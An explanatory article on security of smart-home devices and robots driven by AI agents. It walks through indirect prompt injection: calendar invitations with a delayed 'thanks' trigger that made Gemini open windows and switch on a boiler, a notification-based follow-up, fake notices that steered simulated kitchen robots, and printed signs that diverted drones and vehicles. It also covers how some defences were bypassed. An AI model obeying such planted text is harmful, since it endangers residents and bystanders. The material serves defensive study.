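# Security of physical devices controlled by AI agents

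## From an agent's decision to a physical action

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents act only on files, websites and other software, but some now also switch boilers, open shutters, drive robots and advise the operators of industrial plants. They mostly act on physical objects through Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are objects with sensors or moving parts that a controller can reach over a network, from a light switch to a robot. A device's actuator is the part that changes the physical world, such as a motor, valve, lock or heater. Embodied AI is an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical machine such as a robot.

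Research on the security of these machines predates AI agents. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) presented a public directory of robot flaws, on the grounds that existing databases held too little information about robots. It defined a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access to a system or network. That definition fits a lock with a broken password check better than it fits a case where an agent opens the door for a burglar and every component involved worked as designed.

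### One command, from the model to the motor

Suppose a resident says "unlock the front door" to a home assistant built on a language model. Software turns the speech into text and adds the maker's instructions, a list of available tools, the current state of the house and perhaps the day's calendar entries. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. It then outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names a function ("unlock") and a target ("front door").

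The model has no reliable way to tell which words in its input came from the resident. If a stranger put an instruction in a calendar entry, the model may follow it as if the resident had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is how a calendar invitation got Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home.

Ordinary software then reads the model's tool call and sends a request to whatever controls the lock, which may be a hub (a small computer in the house) or the lock maker's cloud service. The request includes a credential, usually a token that the resident granted once, when they linked the assistant to the lock. The hub or cloud service should check who or what is sending the command (authentication) and whether that sender may give that command to that device (authorisation).

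A command can pass both checks even if nobody in the house wanted it. The token shows that the request came from the resident's assistant, which the resident allowed to work the lock. It doesn't show who wrote the text that led to the tool call. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The hub or cloud service often sends the lock's command through a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and their controllers, often using a protocol named MQTT. The broker labels messages by topic and forwards each one to the devices that have subscribed to its topic. It can check a sender's credential when the sender connects, and it can keep a list of the topics each sender may use. That list has to be narrow. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Shark's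 permissions were so broad that a certificate from one robot vacuum could command other people's vacuums.

The message then reaches the lock's firmware, the software stored in a device to run its hardware. The firmware checks that the message has the right form and, in a decent product, that it came over an encrypted connection from the right broker. It has no record of the resident or the conversation. If the message is valid and on the right topic, the firmware sends current to the motor.

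All of that assumes the firmware is still what the maker wrote. An attacker with root access, which is full control over the software of a computer or device, can turn the bolt without sending any message. Secure boot is a start-up process in which a device runs only software whose digital signature it has checked. The checking starts from the root of trust, which is the hardware and fixed code whose correctness all later checks on the device depend on. A device can also give its hub attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what the device is or what software it is running. Attestation lets the hub verify the lock, whose claimed identity it would otherwise accept without proof.

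The lock's motor runs without performing any checks. The lock then sends back a status message, and the agent tells the resident that the door is open, or later that it is locked again. If the bolt missed its slot and the lock has no sensor to detect that, the agent will wrongly report that the door is locked, with no hint of doubt.

Each check in this chain covers only the previous step. The broker checks the cloud service and the cloud service checks the token, but information about what the resident actually wanted is lost around the tool call. That was tolerable when commands came from an app with a button, because pressing the button directly expressed what the resident wanted.

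Some products leave out even the one-link check. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in the controller software of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people. One of the controller's services passed its input to the operating system unfiltered, so anyone who could reach the service's network port could run commands with full system privileges without logging in. This was possible only if the owner had switched the service on, and the company pointed out that its robots are not meant to be reachable from the internet. In effect, being on the factory network counted as proof of identity, so one infected workstation on the same floor could have been enough to give an attacker access. The company has released a patch, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it became public.

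A robot may instead be controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. The model produces a stream of motions rather than a command such as "unlock" that a hub could compare with a list of permissions, so a check has to judge the motions themselves.

VicOne, a company that sells security for vehicles and robots, built a hacking contest in 2026 whose missions follow much the same chain. Contestants attacked a simulated robot through prompts, tampered AI models, misleading images, cloud services, the protocols robot components use to communicate, and firmware. An attack at any of these points can make a robot unsafe even if all its motors work properly.

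### Security, safety and actions that nobody can take back

Security means resisting an adversary, while safety means avoiding harm from any cause, including a worn bearing, a software bug or a tired operator. Showing that a device is secure takes different evidence from showing that it is safe. A lock with flawless cryptography is unsafe if it traps people in a fire. A lock that opens whenever the power fails lets people escape, but it doesn't keep burglars out during an outage.

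Safety engineers tend to assume that the control software will go wrong at some point, so they add a safety function, a part of a machine or plant whose only task is to bring it to a safe state or keep it there. For example, a boiler's over-temperature cut-out turns off the heat at a fixed limit, whether the excessive setting came from a hacker, a confused agent or the owner. The cut-out is useful against attacks as well as mistakes because it does not depend on who sent the command. For the same reason, this method cannot protect a front door from a burglar, since being unlocked is a normal state for a door and whether it is safe depends on who is coming in.

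Machines that can hurt people should also have safety assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the assurance is tied to that use, a maker who tested a heater under the control of its own app has shown little about the safety of the same heater under an agent that rewrites its schedule forty times a day.

All this is more pressing than ordinary computer security because a backup cannot undo a physical event. A user can restore a deleted file. An agent can lock a door again after ten minutes, but that does nothing about anyone who has already walked in. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026), a report from a security conference in Taiwan, covers a similar argument by Max Cheng, chief executive of VicOne. He argues that an intrusion into a purely digital system may at worst lead to a reinstalled system or leaked data,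 whereas a robot's limbs can injure a person, and no restore key can reverse the injury. Cheng has a product to sell, but he is plainly right on this point.

Stopping a device can also be hazardous. A walking robot that loses power may fall on someone, and the contents of a chemical vessel keep reacting if the process is halted halfway. In many cases, noticing a bad command and reversing it therefore comes too late, and the useful checks are those made before the actuator moves.

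### What changes when the controller is an agent

A person using a phone app reads the screen, presses a button and puts the phone away. An agent differs from that person in ways that affect nearly every step from decision to physical action.

An AI agent needs to read emails, web pages and invitations to be of much use, but this material is untrusted because outsiders can write it. Older apps that people operated by hand did not have this weakness, since text in a calendar entry could not operate them.

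An agent also acts faster than a person can check, so one that controls thirty devices can change all of them before anyone has read the first notification. Requiring the resident to approve every step would solve this but remove most of the reason for having an agent, so designers have to choose which actions need approval. Approval is probably needed to unlock a door but not to dim a lamp.

An agent holds standing permissions at all hours, often over every device in the house. An attacker who can influence the agent doesn't need to compromise the lock, the boiler and the shutters separately.

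Industrial organisations are giving agents and other AI systems similar access, and some are unsure how much they have given. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed organisations that run operational technology (OT), the computers that control plants and machinery. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.

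The second figure is more worrying. The survey report attributes it to the number of parties involved. One company supplies the AI platform, another hosts it, a third makes the automation equipment, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. The figures come from a questionnaire, and nobody inspected the plants, but respondents who admit they don't know are unlikely to be saying so to look good.

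In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. The first three depend only on the command, not on who sent it, so they work equally well against an intruder and a mistake. They suit settings such as temperature or pressure, but a door lock has only two settings, both always within range, so only human approval is useful there.

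### Where the harm can come from

An outside attacker can enter at any link, by planting text for the model, stealing a token, abusing a broker's loose permissions or exploiting the firmware. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, because the machine is already in the house or factory when the attacker takes control. The attackers they consider range from a lone stalker to a state that uses robots to attack ports and fuel depots. The worst of these scenarios are speculative and assume artificial general intelligence in very capable bodies, but they rest on the ordinary premise that an attacker who controls a robot's software can control its movements.

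Attackers also need less skill than before. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy that has tested robots for years, used to find that the need for specialised knowledge of robot software kept some people out. It now considers that barrier gone because AI tools supply the knowledge.

A malicious user is harder to stop in one respect, because they have valid credentials. A former partner whose account still opens the door passes both authentication and authorisation, and so does an owner who tells a robot to hurt someone. The remaining defences are a model that refuses harmful commands, quick removal of old permissions, and physical limits on what the machine can do.

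Suppliers have more control over a device than any customer does, because they write the firmware, run the cloud service, train or buy the model and send the updates. Vermeer and colleagues worry that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary, and they see a greater risk if Chinese firms come to dominate the market. Secure boot does not protect against a malicious or compromised supplier, because it only confirms that the supplier signed the software.

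An agent can take the wrong action even when no adversary is involved. It may unlock the back door when the resident meant the front, or act on a status message that is an hour old. Vermeer and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a misaligned system that pursues goals its makers never intended. The security checks described so far are close to useless against everyday errors, because every credential and signature is valid. Protection has to come from limits on the action, confirmation by a person and independent safety functions.

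According to the RAND paper, existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risks in most settings, provided people apply it properly.

### How many flaws are known

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

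| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, such as by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that the group judged could have serious physical safety effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

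Only 8 of the 1,134 records describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware, so a strong case and locked screws would protect against very few of the flaws researchers have found. These findings depend on where researchers look, however, and cheap, popular robots get more attention than expensive, rare ones. Confirmed fixes exist for 90% of the flaws in AI software, but only about half of those in robots. The true share of repaired robot flaws may be higher, since makers may repair flaws without announcing it.

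These figures cover disclosed flaws, not attacks, and the group stresses that the 81 safety ratings are its own analysis.

It also matters who did the counting, because VicOne gains when robots look dangerous. According to The Robot Report, the company earns its money by helping robot makers and operators find such risks. VicOne helped to build the database, and the researchers behind its LAB R7 organise the Robotic Hacking Community's robot hacking village, according to the community's profile on CTFtime, a website for hacking contests. VicOne describes the community as vendor-neutral. Others can fairly easily check the count of flaws that need no login against the public records, but the figure of 81 depends on judgement and deserves more caution.

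The security firm Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026). Those two types are routers and cameras. Mirai, a ten-year-old program that takes over devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic, made up 92.9% of the distinct malware samples. The data cover only one vendor's customers, but they suggest that most criminals who break into IoT devices at present want the network connection and aren't interested in making the devices move anything. Attackers were also still scanning for old flaws, the oldest in Zscaler's data being a 13-year-old vulnerability in a Linksys router.

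## Gemini and the poisoned calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) got Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home by sending calendar invitations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes how they hid instructions in event titles and sent the invitations to their own accounts. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it, Gemini turned on the lights, opened a window or switched on a boiler. The attack did not require a stolen password or a flaw in any of those devices. Gemini treated the hidden text as instructions when it read the events, and every later check accepted the command as the resident's own.

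### How "thanks" switched on a boiler

Gemini uses a central language model, the orchestrator, to plan the steps for each request and pass them to specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, Google's system for controlling household devices. If the user asks about the week's events, the calendar agent fetches the event titles and returns them to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's context, the text on which it bases its replies, then contains both the titles and the user's own words.

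Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model receives both through a single input. Developers can label outside text or train the model to distrust it, and both methods stop some attacks, but a label is just more text, and training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. The model is useful because it follows requests however people phrase them, so it can also follow requests in an event title.

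*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as outside content influencing an agent that its source has no authority to direct. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that agents often treat retrieved text as an authoritative part of the task, so planted instructions can steer them without breaking any access rule. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2023. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models, though those models are now old.

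Google had anticipated part of the problem and allowed only the orchestrator to launch agents, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. The researchers got around this by instructing the model to do nothing until the user replied with a common word such as "thanks", which let the calendar request finish normally. The user's reply started a new round, in which the orchestrator launched the home agent, as Google's rule allowed. The rule restricted which component could launch an agent, but the system did not track where the instruction from the previous round had come from.

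Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already used a delayed trigger to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The trick depends on earlier text staying in the assistant's context. An assistant also needs that text to let users ask follow-up questions without repeating themselves, a feature users want and Google advertises in *Gemini for Home*, the launch page for its newer home assistant.

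### Fourteen attacks and their scores

Nassi and colleagues list 14 attacks on three versions of the assistant: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. Some lasted for a single conversation and made Gemini insult the user or promote an investment. Others deleted calendar events or controlled devices in the user's home. On Android phones, planted text could also make Gemini open other apps, which let the researchers locate the user, copy the subjects of emails and stream video of the user through Zoom.

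The evidence is stronger for some of the 14 attacks than for others. The researchers rely on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation, and they argue that phishing and a self-spreading worm would follow from attacks they had already carried out. They recorded videos of successful runs for the other attacks. These videos prove that the attacks were possible but don't show how often they would fail.

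They scored each attack with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. It rates impact from negligible to critical in four areas (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and the highest of the four ratings becomes the overall impact. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The appliance attacks scored as follows:

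- 3 for equipment, since a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, at the level of a computing graduate
- 3 for opportunity, since the attack works at any time
- 2 for knowledge, since the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for user interaction, since the victim only has to do something routine

The average is 2.5, and the method counts any score of 2.4 or higher as "very likely". A table then combines impact and likelihood into a level of risk.

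| Action | Operational | Financial | Safety | Privacy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Minor | Negligible | Severe | Critical | Critical |
| Switching on a boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Turning on lights | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |

The researchers rated the risk of four of the 14 attacks as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. That makes 10 of 14, or 71%, high or above. The researchers report 73%, probably because their summary table lists the Zoom attack twice, giving it 15 rows.

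"Very likely" here means easy to carry out. None of the six scores reflects how many people own a window that Gemini can open. The attack also requires the invitation to reach the victim's calendar, and Google lets users restrict their calendar to invitations from known senders or to those they have responded to by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting, and they point out that a former friend or a spouse would often count as a known sender.

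### Whether the owner can simply reverse it

The researchers rated the operational impact of all three appliance attacks as minor, which fits their definition of the term because the user could easily undo them. But the scale measures only how hard an action is to reverse once somebody knows about it. It doesn't measure how long the action lasts before then or what happens in the meantime.

The researchers write that someone who is away might not discover a running boiler for hours or days, but they count this only as a small financial loss. That seems about right for a boiler with a working thermostat and cut-out. If its heater drew 3 kilowatts without pause and electricity cost 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the loss would be about $22 a day and would pass $100, the researchers' limit for a minor loss, on the fifth day. A thermostat would normally stop the heater long before that.

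If the thermostat and cut-out have both failed, the tank can overheat and burst, and switching the boiler off afterwards won't undo the damage. So the "minor" rating holds only if a safety function inside the boiler works. Even then, the cut-out protects only against overheating. An attacker could still freeze the pipes by turning off the heating in an empty house in midwinter.

The rating is wrong for a window in an empty home. Gemini's app runs on a phone, so a resident who types "thanks" in an office can open a window at home without knowing it. A command can close the window in seconds, but a burglar may already be inside by the time anyone sends it. The burglar doesn't control when the resident talks to Gemini, which makes the plan less reliable, but a window that stays open until evening leaves plenty of time to get in.

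The overall score was still high because the method uses the highest of the four ratings. The researchers rated safety severe, since a burglar could climb in, and privacy critical, since somebody could photograph the resident through the window. It is odd that they rated the privacy risk above the safety risk. Without the privacy rating, the overall risk would have been "very high", one level lower. They also rated the financial impact of an open window as negligible, although a burglar could take more than $10,000, which is a critical loss on their scale.

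### Google's fixes and the attack that got past them

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. In June Google told them it had extended user confirmation to risky operations, including device control, tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved the classifiers that look for planted instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, to check the fixes. Google called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although they had run on its live service.

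Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google Workspace, told WIRED that the research had accelerated Google's work on defences and that users should stay involved in certain actions. Google considers such attacks "exceedingly rare" but expects them to continue for some time, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

The researchers also estimated how much a set of five defences would help, without testing them. They expected the likelihood of every attack to fall to "unlikely" and the risk from the window to fall from critical to medium. They assumed that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Even on those assumptions, the average score is 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely".

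On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, SafeBreach reported a new attack by Or Yair, one of the three authors, and published it the following June (SafeBreach, 2026). The attack arrived through phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal, which Gemini can read aloud. It makes the estimate's assumptions look optimistic but doesn't disprove the estimate, because Google's defences differed from the five in it.

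Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* attributes the weakness to a difference between what the user perceives and what Gemini's security check evaluates. Gemini's safeguards therefore authorised actions the user had never knowingly approved. Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu* reports that Yair's demonstrations involved windows, a boiler and the temperature in a home.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the new attack also saved a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attack could not do. This memory belongs to the user's account, so it follows the user to other devices. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that better classifiers had dealt with the problem. It made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says the researchers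 found no evidence of anyone using the attack outside their tests.

### Filtering what the model reads

A classifier checks outside text for planted instructions before the assistant acts on it. It makes sense as a first layer because it requires no effort from the user and can stop known attacks at scale. But it has to recognise each new wording, and attackers can keep rewriting until something passes. Once planted text gets past it and misleads the model, the classifier offers no further protection.

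Another method checks the effect of outside text instead of its wording. Nassi and colleagues suggest running a request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. *AttriGuard* (2026) develops the related idea of tracing each tool call back to what caused it. Comparing two runs would expose a calendar entry that makes the assistant open a window, but it would also flag a legitimate request such as "turn the heating on before my guests arrive", because the right time depends on the calendar.

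In a home, a filter also has to deal with sights and sounds. Someone on television can say "turn off the lights", just as printed text can mislead a robot through its camera. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell such material from a real command. Two of the researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each of the 17 video clips came with a proposed device action, and the system had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. Only three clips called for action, including one of a real fall that should have triggered an emergency alert.

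| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Needed actions completed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Several model calls combined | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The conventional detectors respond to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen, and they acted every time. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote down what such detectors would do in each scene rather than running real ones. The AI models, by contrast, rarely acted wrongly, but they completed almost no genuine requests, and all of them missed the fall. A system that never acted would have scored 82% for accuracy, as high as the best AI configuration.

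The detectors and the vision model were never right about the same clip. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that always chose correctly between them would get 16 of the 17 clips right, or 94.1%. This is an upper limit, and nobody has built such a system.

The test used only 17 clips, so a single changed answer moves the results noticeably. Only three clips involved commands from a screen or loudspeaker, and none involved calendar text, so the test provides little evidence about whether a filter would have stopped the Gemini attack. It does show that a filter can look safe by refusing nearly everything, but a household would soon switch off an assistant that refused so much.

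### Asking the user

User confirmation can stop a harmful action even after planted text has manipulated the model, as long as the model doesn't write the confirmation question. Ordinary code should read the actual tool call and show "Open the bedroom window?" on the user's phone, with a button to approve it. A spoken "yes" in the middle of a conversation is a much weaker safeguard, because the software may treat it as approval for an action the user didn't mean to approve.

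Even a well-designed confirmation prompt fails if people approve by habit. The audio-visual model in the PromptShield Home test asked the user in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on what information it received. Sixteen of its 17 decisions changed between repeated runs, so the frequent asking didn't reflect careful judgement. An assistant that asked so often would probably teach its owners to press "yes" without reading. Confirmation works best when it is limited to a few serious actions, so that the question surprises the user. For example, someone who has just thanked Gemini for reading out the day's meetings has good reason to wonder why it wants to open a window.

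Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a notice afterwards with a button to reverse it. These are useful against mistakes, but the action still goes ahead if nobody responds to the countdown. Requiring confirmation is safer when the resident is asleep or has left the phone in another room, because the window stays shut unless someone agrees to open it.

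### Rules outside the model

The strongest protection comes from ordinary code that limits what the model can do, regardless of what it has read. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for gateways, the small computers that connect IoT devices to a wider network. When the network is attacked, language models propose defences from a fixed list of ten, such as blocking certain senders or dividing the network into segments. Ordinary code then checks that the proposed defences are on the list, don't conflict and don't need more computing power than the gateway has. The gateway therefore activates only defences on the list, however badly an attacker has misled the models.

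The researchers tested the design on ten Raspberry Pi computers with replayed attack traffic. The code rejected 496 of 500 plans in one test and 995 of 1,000 in another, and the gateway fell back on a simple defence such as limiting traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues present this as proof of strict enforcement, but their records include reasons for only 22 and 40 of the rejections, so the models may have produced very few usable plans. They report no test with planted instructions and leave resistance to such manipulation for future work. The guarantee still holds for anything off the list because it depends on the code, not the models.

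A list of permitted actions would not have stopped the calendar attack on its own. If the resident wants Gemini to open windows, the list has to include that action, and a manipulated model can then open them at the wrong time. The code also needs conditions, such as a maximum running time for the boiler or a rule that windows stay closed while nobody is home. It can enforce these without judging whether a request is genuine.

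Nassi and colleagues propose another rule that would have stopped the attack. Once a tool has brought in outside data, the software should not let the assistant launch other agents without the user's confirmation. The rule works even when the model has been fooled, because the software can record which tools have run without relying on the model. It has to stay in force as long as the outside text remains in the conversation, or a delayed trigger would defeat it too. It should also cover messages from other agents, which an attacker may be able to forge, and memories saved from outside text.

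The rule would cause some inconvenience, since a resident who checks the calendar and then asks for the lights would have to confirm the request or start a new conversation. A maker could exempt lamps from the rule. Nassi and colleagues also advise users to review what their assistant may control. A resident who never opens the windows by voice can disconnect them from Gemini so that no calendar invitation can make it open them.

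## Robots misled by prompts and printed text

A resident can disconnect the windows from Gemini, but a robot has to look at shelves, labels and signs to do its job, and a stranger may have written some of them. Text in front of the robot's camera can therefore act as an indirect prompt injection, as the calendar invitation did.

### Planners and movement models

A language model can be used in a robot in two ways. In the more common research design, it is a planner that calls fixed skills. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. The model receives a request such as "clean the kitchen" along with sensor data, and breaks the job into steps. A translation module turns each step into a command for a skill the robot already has, such as "pick up" or "open". After each action, the robot observes the result, and the model corrects the plan if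 something went wrong.

An attacker who misleads a planner can make the robot perform any skill on its list, in any order, but nothing else. Skills that are harmless on their own can still form a harmful sequence. The robot also takes in new observations at every step, so the attacker's text has many chances to reach the model.

Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements directly instead of choosing from a list of skills. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, point out that a misleading image used to affect only how a robot classified an object, but with these models it can directly change what the motors do. An attacker can therefore affect an arm's path and speed as well as its choice of task. Iranmanesh and Liu cite attacks in which visual patches cut such models' task success to zero, and others that made a robot stop responding. *FlowHijack*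 (2026) reports that these models often react more to what they see than to small changes in wording, so someone who can rearrange the objects on a table may have more influence over such a robot than someone who can edit its instructions.

### A false notice in a simulated kitchen

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested how easily injected text can take over a planner. They used LLaMAR, a research system that controls several household robots in a simulator. At each step, one call to a language model sets the subtasks, a second chooses every robot's next action, and a third checks which subtasks are complete. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

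In the main task, a robot had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. In a harder version, the attacker wanted it to shut a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order.

Direct injection added the attacker's text to the task, as a compromised task queue might. Indirect injection added it to the robot's observations instead, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. LLaMAR can't read text in images, so the researchers typed the notice directly into the observation data. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some notices.

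The tests used five kinds of text, with ten runs of each, half direct and half indirect. The table gives the results for one robot and the attack on the mug and egg.

| Attacker's text | Attacker's actions completed | Food items put away | Runs with all food put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 7 of 10 |
| Plain instruction | 35% | 73% | 7 of 10 |
| False claim of authority | 50% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
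| False safety notice | 65% | 37% | 2 of 10 |
| False report of a broken fridge | 10% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Text in the form of a robot command | 65% | 50% | 3 of 10 |

The model completed 50% of the attacker's actions when the plain instruction was part of the task, but 20% when it was only a notice. For the false authority, the safety notice and the command format, the difference was at most 10 percentage points. The report of a broken fridge mostly left the robot stuck, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the work.

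The knife task was harder. Across the three kinds of text the researchers tried, the robot completed an average of 45% of the four steps after direct injection and 15% after indirect injection. Picking up the knife counts as 25%, so an average of 15% means the notice rarely got the robot far into the task. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the gap to an indirect notice never reaching the part of LLaMAR that sets subtasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test the same part read a robot's observations and added the attacker's goal to the subtasks.

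In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs covering both goals, the robot finished its job and also did what the attacker wanted. A monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have recorded those runs as successes. When the model chose a harmful action, the simulator nearly always carried it out, because the researchers had assumed a system with no filter between the model's choice and the robot's movement.

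### How the notice reached a second robot

With two robots, Alice and Bob, LLaMAR still chooses both robots' actions in a single model call. When the researchers added the false safety notice only to Alice's observations, Bob also carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in each of the five runs. When they added it only to Bob's observations, Alice was unaffected in all five runs.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the text. They argue that because Alice's observations come first, the model has already chosen her action when it reaches Bob's notice. This doesn't fit a single call, in which the model receives the whole prompt before it writes any output. Instead, the model seems to tend to give the extra job to the second robot, since Bob did most of the attacker's work both when only Alice had the notice and when both robots had it. The researchers advise designers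 to put robots with untrusted input last in the prompt, but that advice depends on an explanation they haven't established.

The spread also makes an incident hard to investigate. In three of the five runs with the notice in Alice's observations, the two robots put all the food away and also carried out the attacker's task. Someone reviewing the recording would see Bob break the mug and might inspect Bob, even though the text that caused it was in Alice's data. A useful log has to record which robot's input introduced each goal.

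The researchers then gave each robot its own model call containing only its own observations. Bob did none of the attacker's work in five runs with separate calls, but did some in three of five new runs with the shared call. Those groups are too small to prove much alone, but including the five earlier shared-call runs makes the comparison eight of ten against none of five, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Alice still followed the notice in her own observations, so separate calls limited the spread of the attack but did not protect the robot that received the text.

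Even with separate calls, the robots shared a memory, which the researchers used to get around the defence. Eleven reworded notices failed to make Bob act. The twelfth tied the harmful action to Bob's own task, and in one of five runs he broke the egg after putting the food away. In four of the five runs, Bob's written reasoning repeated the false story while he did his normal work, so a monitor reading it could have raised an alarm earlier. Ending a robot's turn as soon as its task is complete would have blocked this attack.

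### Signs, stickers and a flyer

Unlike the kitchen test, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) included the camera. It tested whether signs could change the decisions of vision-language models that guide drones and vehicles. The software searched for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene. The attacker did not need access to the model's internals, but had to know its instructions and be able to test signs on it beforehand. Those conditions may be realistic for robots, many of which use open models, as Max Cheng of VicOne told iThome.

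The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model, made the attacker's choice on images that the search had not used.

| Decision | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which roof a drone should land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Which car is the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| What a car should do next | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

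InternVL chose what the attacker wanted in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. The more capable model was easier to steer, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text. The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, and signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mix of Spanish and English also worked.

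The researchers then printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. The correct command was to stop. With a sign on the other vehicle, GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 87.8% of cases, up from 4.3% with no sign. One response included a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, followed by the conclusion that moving forward was safe because of the sign. The researchers scored the command given for each photograph and didn't count collisions. In a flight simulator, however, the model's choices controlled a drone, and a sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

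Printed text can mislead a robot without giving it an instruction. In simulated homes, Iranmanesh and Liu placed stickers printed with the name of the object a robot had to fetch. When the robot saw a sticker near another object, it could record that object under the wrong name in its map of the home. The false label stayed in the map after the sticker was out of view, and the robot then picked up and delivered the wrong object.

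The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, but this figure is not the failure rate of the original robot. The robot rarely completed the job even without an attack, so the researchers started with 1,199 trials and kept only those in which they could separate the sticker's effect from ordinary failures. The robot's original vision software also ignores printed words when it names objects, so they added CLIP, a widely used model that printed words are known to mislead. The result shows how a reading error can lead a robot to deliver the wrong object.

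VicOne demonstrated this kind of attack live on a robot dog at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan. According to iThome, the company had trained a vision-language-action model to make the dog raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and form a heart at a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog switched to the punching gesture.

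This is a vendor's demonstration using a model it trained itself, and the iThome report does not give the number of attempts. The flyer also covered part of the picture, so VicOne would have needed to show the dog a flyer of the same size with harmless text to establish that the words caused the change. Even if they did, the flyer only changed which of two already learned gestures the dog made.

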